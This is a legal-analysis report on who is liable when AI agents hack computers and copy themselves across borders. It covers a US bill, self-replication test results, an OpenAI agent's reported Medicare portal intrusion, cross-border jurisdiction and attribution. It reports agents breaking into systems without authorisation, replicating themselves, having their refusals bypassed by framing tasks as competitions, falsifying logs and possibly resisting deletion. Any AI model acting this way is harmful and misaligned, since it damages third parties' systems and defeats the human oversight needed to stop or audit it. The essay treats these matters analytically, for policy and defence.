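Senator Hawley's proposal would make an operator liable under the CFAA if it knowingly ran an agent that "recklessly" caused damage or loss through hacking. Hawley seems to mean that the operator must be reckless. He wrote in the Washington Post that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Prosecutors would then no longer have to prove that anyone intended the agent to enter the victim's computer, which is the main obstacle under the present law. But the wording could also mean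 that the agent must be reckless, in which case a court would have to decide whether software can knowingly take a risk.

A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. "Had reason to know" is close to negligence, so this standard is lower than the one for operators. It is also lower than the one Hawley described in his article, which covered companies that know what their agents can do. The lower standard has a clear advantage, because if only actual knowledge counted, a developer could protect itself by never testing its agents for hacking ability.

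The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers from committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offences. Murphy says the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly "or face prison time". To imprison an executive, prosecutors would presumably have to show that the executive personally met the standard for an operator or developer, unless Congress also adopted a rule like the one used to convict the supermarket president John Park.

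In the invented case, the California company is both developer and operator. If it was testing the agent's hacking ability, it knew the agent could hack. It would probably be guilty as a developer if nobody had checked whether the test was connected to the internet. As an operator, it would be guilty only if someone had recognised the risk, for example because the agent had reached the internet a week earlier and staff had carried on. If the company had isolated the test properly, it would have a good defence in both roles. The person renting the German server wouldn't be liable as an operator, because he didn't knowingly run the agent.

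If the Australian supplier sued for its A$400,000, a developer that had failed to build in reasonable safeguards would probably rely on the CFAA's bar on claims for negligently designed software. Unless the senators changed that rule, the developer standard might help prosecutors but not the supplier.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) makes the usual case against the bill. It argues that heavy penalties would discourage AI development while America is competing with China, and that the bill is like making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers escaped in one of its cars. The comparison fits a case where a criminal orders an agent to break into a bank, because there is a human robber to prosecute, but in July no human was directing the agent. Even in the bank case, the bill would not hold a developer liable if it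 had reasonable safeguards.

The concern about competition is more serious, though it depends on what "reasonable" means. Checking a network connection wouldn't slow anyone down. But "reasonable" is as hard to define here as "adequate" containment would be in an endangerment offence, and executives who face prison might cancel useful security tests. Congress could reduce that risk by defining minimum precautions, or by using civil penalties for carelessness and reserving criminal charges for recklessness.

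The bill is harder to apply to open-weight models. A model that writes good software can usually find faults in software too, so its developer has reason to know that it can hack. Once the developer publishes the parameters, other people can remove the safeguards and the developer can't restore them. A strict reading of "reasonable safeguards" might therefore make it a crime to publish such a model. Some people would welcome that result, but Congress should decide the question openly instead of leaving it to a criminal court.

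The bill was not law when Dickinson Wright discussed it on 9 November, and RedState thought it unlikely to pass in the current Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won control of the next Congress in November and have stressed the need for regulation, HeadTopics reports, but Trump has repeatedly rejected new rules and could veto the bill. On 7 October a House Democrat also circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

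None of these proposals could make the July break-in a crime, because the Constitution bars Congress from punishing conduct that was legal when it happened.

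## Who answers for copies running on other people's machines?

The company that lost control of an agent would probably still have to pay for careless damage by its copies months later, if the risk of that kind of harm is what made the company's conduct careless. The company is less likely to have to pay if a stranger knowingly takes over a copy and uses it for his own crime. The owner of a machine running a copy is normally another victim, unless he learns about the copy and leaves it running. These answers are inferences from older cases about fires, stolen trucks and escaped offenders, because no court was known to have ruled on a self-copying agent by mid-November 2026.

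### Remote work, leftover code and full copies

In the July attack, the agents worked remotely through other people's computers, so OpenAI could stop them by ending the runs. But an agent can also install ordinary code that runs without the agent. Shutting down Claude Mythos 5, for example, would not have removed its malicious package from the systems that ran it.

Self-replication is a different problem because ending the original run doesn't stop the copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines a complete replica as one that includes the model's weights (its trained parameters), its application code and the software it needs to run.

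### How well can agents copy themselves?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses 20 tests called RepliBench to separately measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing themselves on a machine and staying there. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in practice, or that it would try to.

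*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers told each agent to break into a server in a closed network and set up a working model there.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
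| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT models could not reach their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction.

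These were easy targets. The researchers planted a single security flaw in each one, added no defences and gave the agents its address. Each target also needed a powerful graphics processor, and Air and colleagues think that finding such machines would be the main obstacle on the real internet. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares the test environment to "soft jelly" and says that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable. A simulation by Palisade produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, but it assumed an unlimited supply of such targets, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*.

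Smaller models could remove the need for expensive machines. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report tests at Anthropic and predict that small models may be months away from copying themselves onto devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. According to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. But the machines had an open connection that needed no login, and the model directing the work ran on a separate server because the machines were too small to run it. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux software project, objects that the experiments therefore showed no self-replication at all, and under the strict definition he is right. In another test, a model spread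 across 15 television boxes produced 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, so a step of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes.

In all the successful runs above, the researchers had told the agents to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure, but also note that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts. These results matter to a court mainly as evidence of what a developer could foresee. A laboratory can no longer call self-replication unimaginable, but as of November 2026 it could still argue that a copy was unlikely to survive outside a prepared test.

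### The two copies, a month later

Suppose one of the two copies in the invented example is on a workstation in an architect's office in Dublin, and the other is on a cloud server that a start-up rents. The California company ended its own run on the first day.

A month later the architect's copy, still trying to complete its test, breaks into a dental clinic. The company might argue that some event since the test was an intervening cause, meaning one that ends its responsibility for what follows. The passage of a month is not enough to count as one. American courts generally ask whether the harm came from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless, and one risk of a badly isolated hacking test is that the agent will keep hacking. California's ban on the autonomy defence would also stop the company from blaming the copy.

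English law gives the company a slightly better argument. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped at night from a supervised camp on an island and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable for its officers' carelessness, even though the boys chose to do the damage. But Lord Diplock, one of the judges, would have limited the duty to people with property nearby that the boys were likely to take or damage while escaping. On that view, the Australian supplier might have a claim and the dentist, a month later, might not. The comparison is imperfect because a copy on the internet is equally close to everyone.

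The copy might then drop its test and start mining cryptocurrency on the clinic's computers. This change of goal could defeat a vicarious liability claim, if the law ever extends vicarious liability to AI agents. It matters less in negligence, because the clinic suffers the same kind of harm whatever the copy's goal. The company would have a stronger argument if the copy did something quite unlike hacking, such as writing forged wills, unless the company's tests had shown similar behaviour.

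Responsibility shifts further when a stranger decides to use a copy for crime. Suppose the start-up's system administrator finds the second copy, works out what it is and orders it to steal card numbers. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied heroin had not caused the death of an adult who freely chose to inject it. The administrator's theft would similarly be his own crime. The developer might still be liable alongside him in a civil case, because in American courts a later crime does not usually end a defendant's responsibility if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. If the administrator only noticed a high electricity bill and ignored it, he would not have adopted the copy's actions as his own.

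The dentist would also have to prove where the copy came from. If the agent couldn't reach its own weights and installed an open-weight model instead, as Claude and GPT did in Palisade's tests, the architect's workstation would contain another developer's model, and an investigator might suspect the wrong company. The California company would still have caused the copying, but the evidence for that would be in instructions and logs, which an agent can change.

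### The duty to act

People generally have no legal duty to protect strangers from a danger unless they created it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because, although he had started the fire by accident, he did nothing about it once he knew.

A British prosecutor could use *Miller* against the engineer who watches the agent inside the supplier's database and does nothing, though nobody seems to have tested whether inaction can count as an "unauthorised act". Massachusetts' highest court applied a similar principle in *Commonwealth v. Levesque* (2002), when it let manslaughter charges proceed against a couple over the deaths of six firefighters. The couple had accidentally started a warehouse fire and left without reporting it. But that case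 involved a threat to life, and the CFAA still requires intentional access.

German law could go further. In 1990 the Federal Court of Justice upheld convictions of managers who had failed to recall a leather spray after customers reported breathing problems. A prosecutor might combine that duty to act with German law's broad concept of intent to charge managers who knew two copies were loose, accepted that the copies would break into more computers, and did nothing.

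The duty also matters in civil law. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a person whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if the original conduct was blameless. A company whose carefully isolated agent escaped through an unforeseeable flaw could therefore become liable for failing to take reasonable care after finding out. As with strict liability, most losses from hacking would not be covered because they are not physical harm.

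Reasonable care would presumably include ending the original run, cancelling stolen credentials and preserving the logs. The company should also warn every owner and host it can identify, and publish signs that would help others recognise a copy. But it can't log in to the architect's workstation and delete the copy without his permission or a court order, because its staff would be intentionally entering a computer they had no right to enter. An unauthorised clean-up could therefore be closer to the federal hacking offence than the escape was.

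Reporting laws are of limited help. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the supplier's A$400,000 loss wouldn't qualify. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promised to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, including cases where a model copies out its own weights. Both sets of reports go to authorities, so the architect might still hear nothing.

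### How the agent got loose

The most plausible defendant depends on how the agent got onto the internet.

| Origin | Most plausible defendant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Escape from a test | The company that ran the test, and any outside tester that left the gap | Proving carelessness and linking the copy to the test |
| Theft of a model | The thief, then the developer if its security was poor | Finding the thief; showing that the developer had to guard against him |
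| Publication as an open-weight model | Whoever set the agent running | Finding that person; the publisher had no control over him |
| Deliberate release | Whoever released it | Finding him |

Deliberate release is the simplest case, because the releaser is in the same position as Morris with his worm.

The closest precedents for stolen models involve vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the California Supreme Court held that a driver who leaves the key in an ordinary car generally owes no duty to people the thief injures. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the court upheld liability for a two-ton truck left overnight with the key inside, in an area where theft was likely. A truck is harder to control than a car and can do more damage. An advanced model that is good at hacking looks more like the truck, particularly if the developer knew that capable thieves wanted it. A developer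 with excellent security would have a good defence.

People disagree about whether those who publish a model's weights should answer for what its copies do, because publishing is deliberate and can't be reversed. AISI adds that the developer can't patch weaknesses found later. Palisade's results support holding publishers responsible, since the models that copied their own weights were all open. The models' trained refusals were also a weak barrier. Qwen models often declined to break in, but the researchers could get round this by describing the task as a competition or a safety test.

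But a publisher doesn't choose the target or start the agent, and the person who does is usually making a free decision. Researchers and defenders also need open models, including for experiments like Palisade's. Palisade's results make blame harder to assign too, because Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, installed Qwen's weights far more reliably than the large Qwen model installed its own. If a customer's Claude agent spread Qwen across the internet, Qwen's publisher would have supplied the weights, but Anthropic's model would have done the hacking.

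The strength of a claim against a publisher should probably depend on causation. A publisher added a new risk if its own tests had shown that its model could spread and it released the model before anyone else had released anything comparable. If ten equally capable models were already public, a victim would struggle to show that an eleventh made any difference. Relying on causation therefore favors later publishers, which is one reason to want legislators to set a rule instead.

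### The machine's owner and the cloud host

The architect in Dublin committed no crime, because he did nothing except own a computer. He could himself claim the cost of the electricity and repairs.

If the computer's owner had ignored security updates for years, the dentist might accuse him of negligence. That claim would be difficult to win because courts are reluctant to make owners pay for wrongs that others commit through their property. It is hard to find a case in which the owner of a hacked computer had to compensate the intruder's next victim.

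A computer owner's legal position is worse once somebody tells him that a copy is running on his machine. In *Goldman v Hargrave* (1967), lightning set fire to a tree on a farm in Western Australia. The farmer felled the tree but left it to burn out, and the wind carried the fire to his neighbours. The Privy Council held him liable, although he hadn't started the fire, because he knew of the danger and could have put it out with little effort. It said that the duty depends on the particular owner's resources. The case concerned land, so it applies to computers only by analogy, but unplugging a workstation takes almost no effort or money.

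The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 can protect the start-up's cloud provider. Under the act, a hosting company isn't liable for information it stores at a customer's request if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. To be protected from a claim for damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it knows, it keeps the protection only if it acts quickly to remove the material or block access. Governments can't require it to monitor everything its customers store.

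A notice gives the host knowledge if a careful host could see the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The dentist's logs, showing an attack from a particular server, would probably be enough. A complaint that a customer is running a suspicious AI model probably wouldn't be, because large model transfers and AI servers are routine, as Air and colleagues point out. It is also unclear whether the protection covers an agent that broke in, since the customer never asked the host to store it. Even a host that loses the protection is liable only if national law gives the victim a claim.

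American law has notice-and-removal rules for copyright and intimate images but no general equivalent for hacking programs. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provides. A host would probably rely on it, but a claim that the host left an attacking program running isn't obviously about publishing, and the section doesn't block federal prosecutions. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court required conscious and culpable participation, and held that platforms had not aided a terrorist attack just by failing to remove supporters of the group behind it. A cloud company that ignores one email is therefore fairly safe from a claim of aiding the agent, but it takes a much greater risk if it keeps charging a customer for a server it knows is attacking hospitals.

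### Removal under a court order

Authorities already remove malicious programs from private computers without asking each owner first. The most useful precedent involves PlugX, a program that the US Justice Department says hackers working for the Chinese government used. One version spread through USB drives and kept infecting computers after its operators had apparently abandoned it. French police and the security company Sekoia gained control of the internet address that infected machines contacted for instructions, and found that they could command PlugX to delete itself.

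The FBI tested the command to check that it did not harm anything else. Starting in August 2024, it obtained nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania, and by January 2025 it had removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. It then notified the owners through their internet providers.

Since 2016, a federal procedural rule has let one judge authorise remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts as part of an investigation under the CFAA's damage provisions. Soon after an agent escaped, investigators could hardly rule out a human attacker, so a judge would probably grant the warrant. If they later concluded that nobody intended the break-in, they might no longer be investigating a crime, and might need the owners' consent or a civil order instead.

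The technical method would work poorly on AI agents. PlugX took commands from one address and contained its own delete command, but a full copy of an agent needs no outside instructions, so there may be no address to seize. Palisade's copies also differed in setup, which would make a single removal program less reliable. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to produce, while the median company took 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report that Air and colleagues cite. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that in a test on an isolated network, individual attacks often failed but the remaining copies kept trying, because the group had no single point of failure.

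An agent might also resist deletion. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a simulated test in which agents that detected conflicting activity on a shared machine disabled accounts and stopped one another's processes. The agents were not resisting police, but investigators would have to expect that a visible attempt to delete a copy could prompt it to interfere or move to another machine.

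No agent can prevent a machine's owner from cutting the power, though. For two copies on known machines, a phone call to the architect and an order to the cloud provider would probably work better than any removal program. For thousands of copies on television boxes, somebody would have to find the owners and persuade them to act, which could cost far more than the original damage. A court might make the developer pay for that. In *People v. ConAgra*, the lead-paint case behind California's nuisance claim against OpenAI, the companies had to pay to remove the hazard from people's homes.

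## Which country can prosecute, and how is the source found?

Several countries can usually claim the right to prosecute an AI agent's break-in, because an agent can start in one country, work through a second and do damage in a third. Whichever country prosecutes must still prove the guilty mind that hacking offences require. Investigators must also connect the break-in to a company, and in the best-known cases of 2026 they could do that only after the company came forward.

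### Grounds for prosecution

Jurisdiction here means a state's power to apply its criminal law to someone's conduct. Its main basis is territory. A state can prosecute crimes committed within its borders, and most states also claim jurisdiction over crimes that begin abroad but take effect at home. Many also claim it over crimes their citizens and companies commit abroad. Some claim it over certain crimes committed against their citizens abroad, which is more controversial.

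Schultz (2025), in *Personhood, Crimes and Criminal Liability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, imagines an American in Romania who hacks into a computer in Bulgaria and uses it to extort money from an Italian on holiday in Malta. All five countries have some connection with the crime. Schultz suggests treating cyberspace partly like the high seas, where a ship's flag or the nationality of the offender or victim can determine which country prosecutes. The comparison isn't very helpful for AI agents, because an agent has no flag and every server is in some country, whereas the high seas belong to no state. The usual problem online is that too many countries can claim jurisdiction.

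In the invented example, three countries have a claim from the start.

| Country | Connection | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An American company ran the test in California | Nobody intended the agent to enter the database |
| Germany | The agent worked through a server there | Most of the harm fell elsewhere, and German criminal law doesn't apply to companies |
| Australia | The database and the A$400,000 loss were there | Nobody intended the access, and any suspect is in California |

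Ireland could also claim jurisdiction over the copy on the architect's workstation in Dublin. A manager might be easier to convict in Germany than in California because German law defines intention broadly, but German authorities could impose only a regulatory fine on the company.

International law has no general rule for ranking these claims. American prosecutors would be in the best practical position, because the staff and the records are in California. If they decided not to charge anyone, Australia could still bring its own case.

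### ILOVEYOU and extradition

On 4 May 2000, people around the world began receiving an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and an attachment that looked like a love letter. Opening the attachment started a program that overwrote files and sent itself to everyone in the victim's address book. It reached tens of millions of computers and caused damage estimated in the billions of dollars. Within days, investigators traced it to Manila and identified a computing student, Onel de Guzman. Many years later, he admitted writing it and said he had wanted to steal passwords to use the internet without paying.

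The Philippines had no law against releasing such a program. Prosecutors charged de Guzman under a law on credit cards and similar devices, but the justice department dropped the charges in August because that law didn't apply. The country had enacted a law against hacking and viruses in June, about six weeks after the email, but it could not apply to what he had already done.

The United States could not have him extradited either. Under the rule of dual criminality, a state normally hands over a suspect only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. The offences can have different names and wording, but they usually have to be serious enough. The treaty between the United States and Australia generally requires a possible prison term of more than one year in both countries. The basic CFAA offence of taking information carries a maximum of exactly one year, so a simple break-in might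 not qualify even if it was intentional.

Most countries now have hacking laws, so the developer of an AI agent is unlikely to avoid prosecution for lack of one, as de Guzman did. But a similar gap could open if one country makes it a crime to let an agent escape and another doesn't. Australia is considering such an offence. If it creates one, an Australian court might have jurisdiction over a manager in California, but the United States would refuse to extradite her because she had committed no crime under American law.

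Extradition also applies only to human beings. Australia could instead summon a foreign company to court and collect any fine from its Australian assets. A large laboratory with Australian customers would have good reason to appear, but a small company with no business there could probably ignore the summons.

### The Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, known as the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in 2001. About 80 states have joined, including the United States, Germany and Australia. Each must criminalize hacking and several related acts, and claim jurisdiction over those offences when they happen on its territory. According to the convention's explanatory report, this includes an attack from abroad on a computer in the country.

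States must also claim jurisdiction over offences their citizens commit abroad, if the conduct is a crime where it happens, but they can opt out of this rule. When several states claim the same offence, the convention requires them to consult each other "where appropriate" about who should prosecute. In the invented example, American, German and Australian prosecutors could agree to leave the case to one country, but they would not have to.

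The convention is much less useful for deciding whether the company is guilty. Article 12 requires states to make companies liable in two situations:

- A person in a leading position commits the offence for the company's benefit.
- A leading person fails to supervise or control somebody, which makes it possible for that somebody, a natural person acting under the company's authority, to commit the offence for the company's benefit.

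The liability can be criminal, civil or administrative. The supervision rule applies only when the offender whom managers failed to control is a human being, so it does not cover a badly run test like OpenAI's, even though the company's managers arguably failed to control their agents. The convention also requires states to punish unauthorised access only "when committed intentionally". Neither part of Article 12 therefore covers a company whose agent breaks in without any human intending it.

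States can criminalise more conduct than the Budapest Convention requires. Australia, for example, could make it an offence to let an AI agent escape, but the convention's other members would have no duty to create the same offence.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The United Nations General Assembly adopted a second treaty, the Convention against Cybercrime, in December 2024. It covers much the same hacking offences as the Budapest Convention and adds crimes such as grooming children online and sharing intimate images without consent. It also provides for states to exchange electronic evidence of other serious crimes, those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Human rights groups and technology companies have objected that governments could use these powers against journalists, political opponents and security researchers.

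The UN convention lets a state claim jurisdiction over a crime because the victim is one of its nationals, but doesn't require it to. Its rule on companies is looser than Article 12. States must make companies liable for "participation" in the offences, in line with their own legal principles, but the rule doesn't describe a human offender. This may make little practical difference for AI agents, because the convention's hacking offences also require intention. A state would still have to find somebody whose intention it could attribute to the company, or change its own law so that it didn't need such a person.

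The UN convention was not yet in force in early 2026. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025 and gained 72 signatures there, but the United States did not sign. Signing only shows that a state intends to join. The convention takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it, and far fewer than 40 had ratified it by early 2026.

### The Medicare portal

Australia is the first country to face these questions over its own computers. The American advocacy groups allege an intrusion into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in their lawsuit, and both the Australian government and OpenAI have confirmed the intrusion. Ministers say the agent was researching medical spending and took no personal information.

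The government learned about the breach very slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The agent got into the portal early on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the break-in, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

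Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for the delay but also said investigators would examine why the government's own systems missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Both complaints seem fair, and Australia might never have known about the intrusion without OpenAI's email.

Australia's Criminal Code applies its computer offences to conduct that occurs entirely abroad if the conduct has a result in Australia. These offences can therefore apply to a foreign company whose agent enters an Australian server. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie says the most likely federal offence is unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data. It carries up to two years in prison.

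Foreign defendants have two protections. They have a defence if the country where they acted has no corresponding offence, but an American company would find that hard to argue because of the CFAA. The attorney-general must also consent in writing to the prosecution, so a case against a company like OpenAI would be partly a political decision.

The prosecution must prove that the defendant caused the access, meant to cause it and knew it was unauthorised. Hattie thinks this will be "very difficult" when an agent does something its operator did not direct or foresee. OpenAI says its models "took actions we did not intend", and the published timeline suggests that nobody there knew about the access until August. Australia's corporate-culture rule might help prosecutors prove intent and knowledge, but they would still have to attribute the physical act to the company.

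OpenAI's lawyers could also dispute whether the data was "restricted", meaning held behind an access control system. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had used the public reporting interface "without a private account or password". But the agent read non-public files and wrote a small test file, so a court would probably find that it had got past some kind of control. The lawyers would at least make the prosecution prove which control that was.

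Accounts differ on what the agent did on the other government websites it visited. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said it had used three of them as any member of the public might, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026). But according to the later timeline in Information Age, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. Australian law also punishes attempts, but they too require intention.

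In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry into AI. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that disclosure was currently voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

The Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This explanation is odd, since the victim was a government agency and the prime minister had announced the break-in to the world's press. HeadTopics also says the agent broke no current law, but no court had ruled on that.

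In September, Albanese said there would "obviously be legal consequences". But Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that by 10 November he was calling the incident minor, and that he did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law. The Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties.

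That day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies, but did not publish the review. It plans to legislate in 2027 and to create an AI safety regulator that can impose large penalties. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) points out that, under the recommendation on criminal law, officials need only consider options. One option is to punish serious breaches of the new regulations. Another is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed did something harmful and it had not taken reasonable precautions.

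Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The recommended offence applies to developers, though, so a business that bought a well-made agent and carelessly gave it administrator passwords might escape liability. The government would also have to decide how much harm is enough, since the prime minister thinks the Medicare incident did very little harm.

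Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them. To prosecute executives in California, Australia would need to have them extradited, which would depend on whether the United States had a matching offence. A regulator's fine would be easier to enforce against a company that wants to keep selling in Australia.

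### Connecting an agent to a company

Hugging Face could reconstruct the July break-in action by action from its own logs, but could not identify the model or the company until OpenAI came forward. A victim's logs usually show which commands arrived and which internet addresses they came from. OpenAI's agents worked partly through other people's accounts and a program on Modal, so the addresses could have led investigators to innocent customers first.

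To prove where an attack came from, an investigator would ideally match the victim's logs, the logs of any computers in between, and the developer's transcript of what its agent did. For example, if the name and creation time of the test file on the Medicare server match a command in OpenAI's transcript, that is strong evidence that the transcript describes this break-in. The transcript would also show what the agent had been told to do, which the victim's logs can't.

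All of these records have weaknesses. Companies delete old logs to save space, so evidence from June may be gone by September. Agents can falsify entries, as some did in the July incident. The developer decides what to search for and what to hand over, unless a court or another authority compels it to disclose more.

Australian police need time to compel an American company to hand over data. The Budapest Convention lets them ask the United States to have the data preserved for at least 60 days while they make a formal request for it. A newer agreement between the two countries lets Australian authorities demand data directly from American service providers, but not when the order targets an American company or citizen, or when the crime has a maximum sentence below three years. Both exclusions apply to the likely Medicare offence, so police would have to use the slower route through the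 American government.

Developers could give each agent an **identifier**, a label that the agent attaches to its requests to websites, ideally with a digital signature that other agents can't forge. The label might give the developer's name and a number for the particular run. A website could then complain to the right company within minutes, instead of waiting months to learn which company to contact.

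This would work well for an ordinary shopping agent whose developer wants websites to trust it, but much less well against an agent that has escaped. An agent that controls its own software can leave out the identifier, and a missing identifier proves nothing, because human visitors don't have one either. If an agent breaks in through somebody else's computer, the victim may see only that computer. An agent could also steal another agent's signing key and make an innocent company look guilty. An identifier with a valid signature and matching records from the developer is therefore stronger evidence than a missing one.

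Even without the developer's help, police who seize a computer with a full copy of an agent on it can compare its weights with those of published models. An exact match identifies the model but not the person who started the agent. To find that person, police would need other evidence, such as the original instructions, the account that paid for the first server, or records from the company that rented it out. This evidence may not identify a careful criminal, who might have used stolen accounts at every step.

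Krook includes a scenario with an anonymous user because a court that doesn't know who gave the instructions can't tell what that person intended. The same logs could result whether a thief ordered a break-in or a student asked for help with homework.

**Incident reports.** Mandatory reporting could fill part of the gap when the developer is willing to obey the law. Australia's review recommends considering "mandatory, time-bound" reporting of misbehaviour by AI models as well as of break-ins. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the intrusion and at least another 29 to report it. Under a five-day deadline that began on discovery, the Australian government would have known by about 17 August instead of 10 September. The deadline would not have helped OpenAI discover the intrusion sooner, which a company can do only by watching its agents more closely.

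A reporting duty could even discourage companies from looking for incidents, since a company that doesn't look has none to report. The law would therefore need to require monitoring too. The Australian review also suggests exploring protection for companies that report promptly, modelled on existing "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what government agencies may do with information about a cyber incident. Stronger protection should produce more reports, but prosecutors might then be unable to use a report against the company that wrote it. They would have to find the same facts elsewhere, though they would at least know from the report where to look.

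No reporting law will produce a report about a copy that its developer has lost track of, or about an open-weight model run by an unknown person. In those cases, the first report will probably come from a victim or a cloud company.

### When a government is responsible

A government is responsible under international law for a private company's break-in if the company acted on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, but not just because the company is based on its territory. If an American agency had ordered OpenAI to attack the Medicare portal, Australia could hold the United States responsible, but nothing suggests that this happened.

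A government can also be at fault for failing to act. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after British warships struck mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about the minefield and did not warn the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this is a binding duty in cyberspace, and many that accept it would apply it only to serious harm.

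The Medicare intrusion would not meet that standard. No published evidence suggests that American officials knew of it in June, and OpenAI found out in August. Australia would have a better argument if it had told the US government that a copy of an agent in an American data centre was attacking Australian hospitals, and American authorities had done nothing even though they could have shut the copy down. Australia would probably have to make that argument through diplomacy, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

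## What has the Athens Roundtable said, and does it apply to AGI?

The Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, an international forum that began in 2019, appears never to have said who is responsible when an AI agent spreads across the internet and commits crimes. Participants at its 2025 meeting in London discussed self-replication, autonomous hacking and liability, but as separate subjects and before the incidents of 2026. Much of their advice would also apply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work, as long as someone can still find and stop it.

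### From legal software to red lines

The Athens Roundtable was founded by The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, and ELONtech, a group of law and technology researchers, according to the programme for its fourth edition (Athens Roundtable, 2022). It meets under the patronage of the Greek president. Officials, judges, company executives and campaigners attend, but they cannot make law there, and a court could treat their conclusions only like any other policy paper.

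The first Athens Roundtable was about AI as a tool for lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *Trustworthiness of AI in Law Debated at International Roundtable* (2019) reports that more than 80 people met in Athens that September to debate whether AI products for legal work function as intended, and whether the people who run them are competent. *AI and the rule of law*, from the Jain Family Institute, a research organisation that sent two staff members, adds that participants discussed educating the legal profession about AI.

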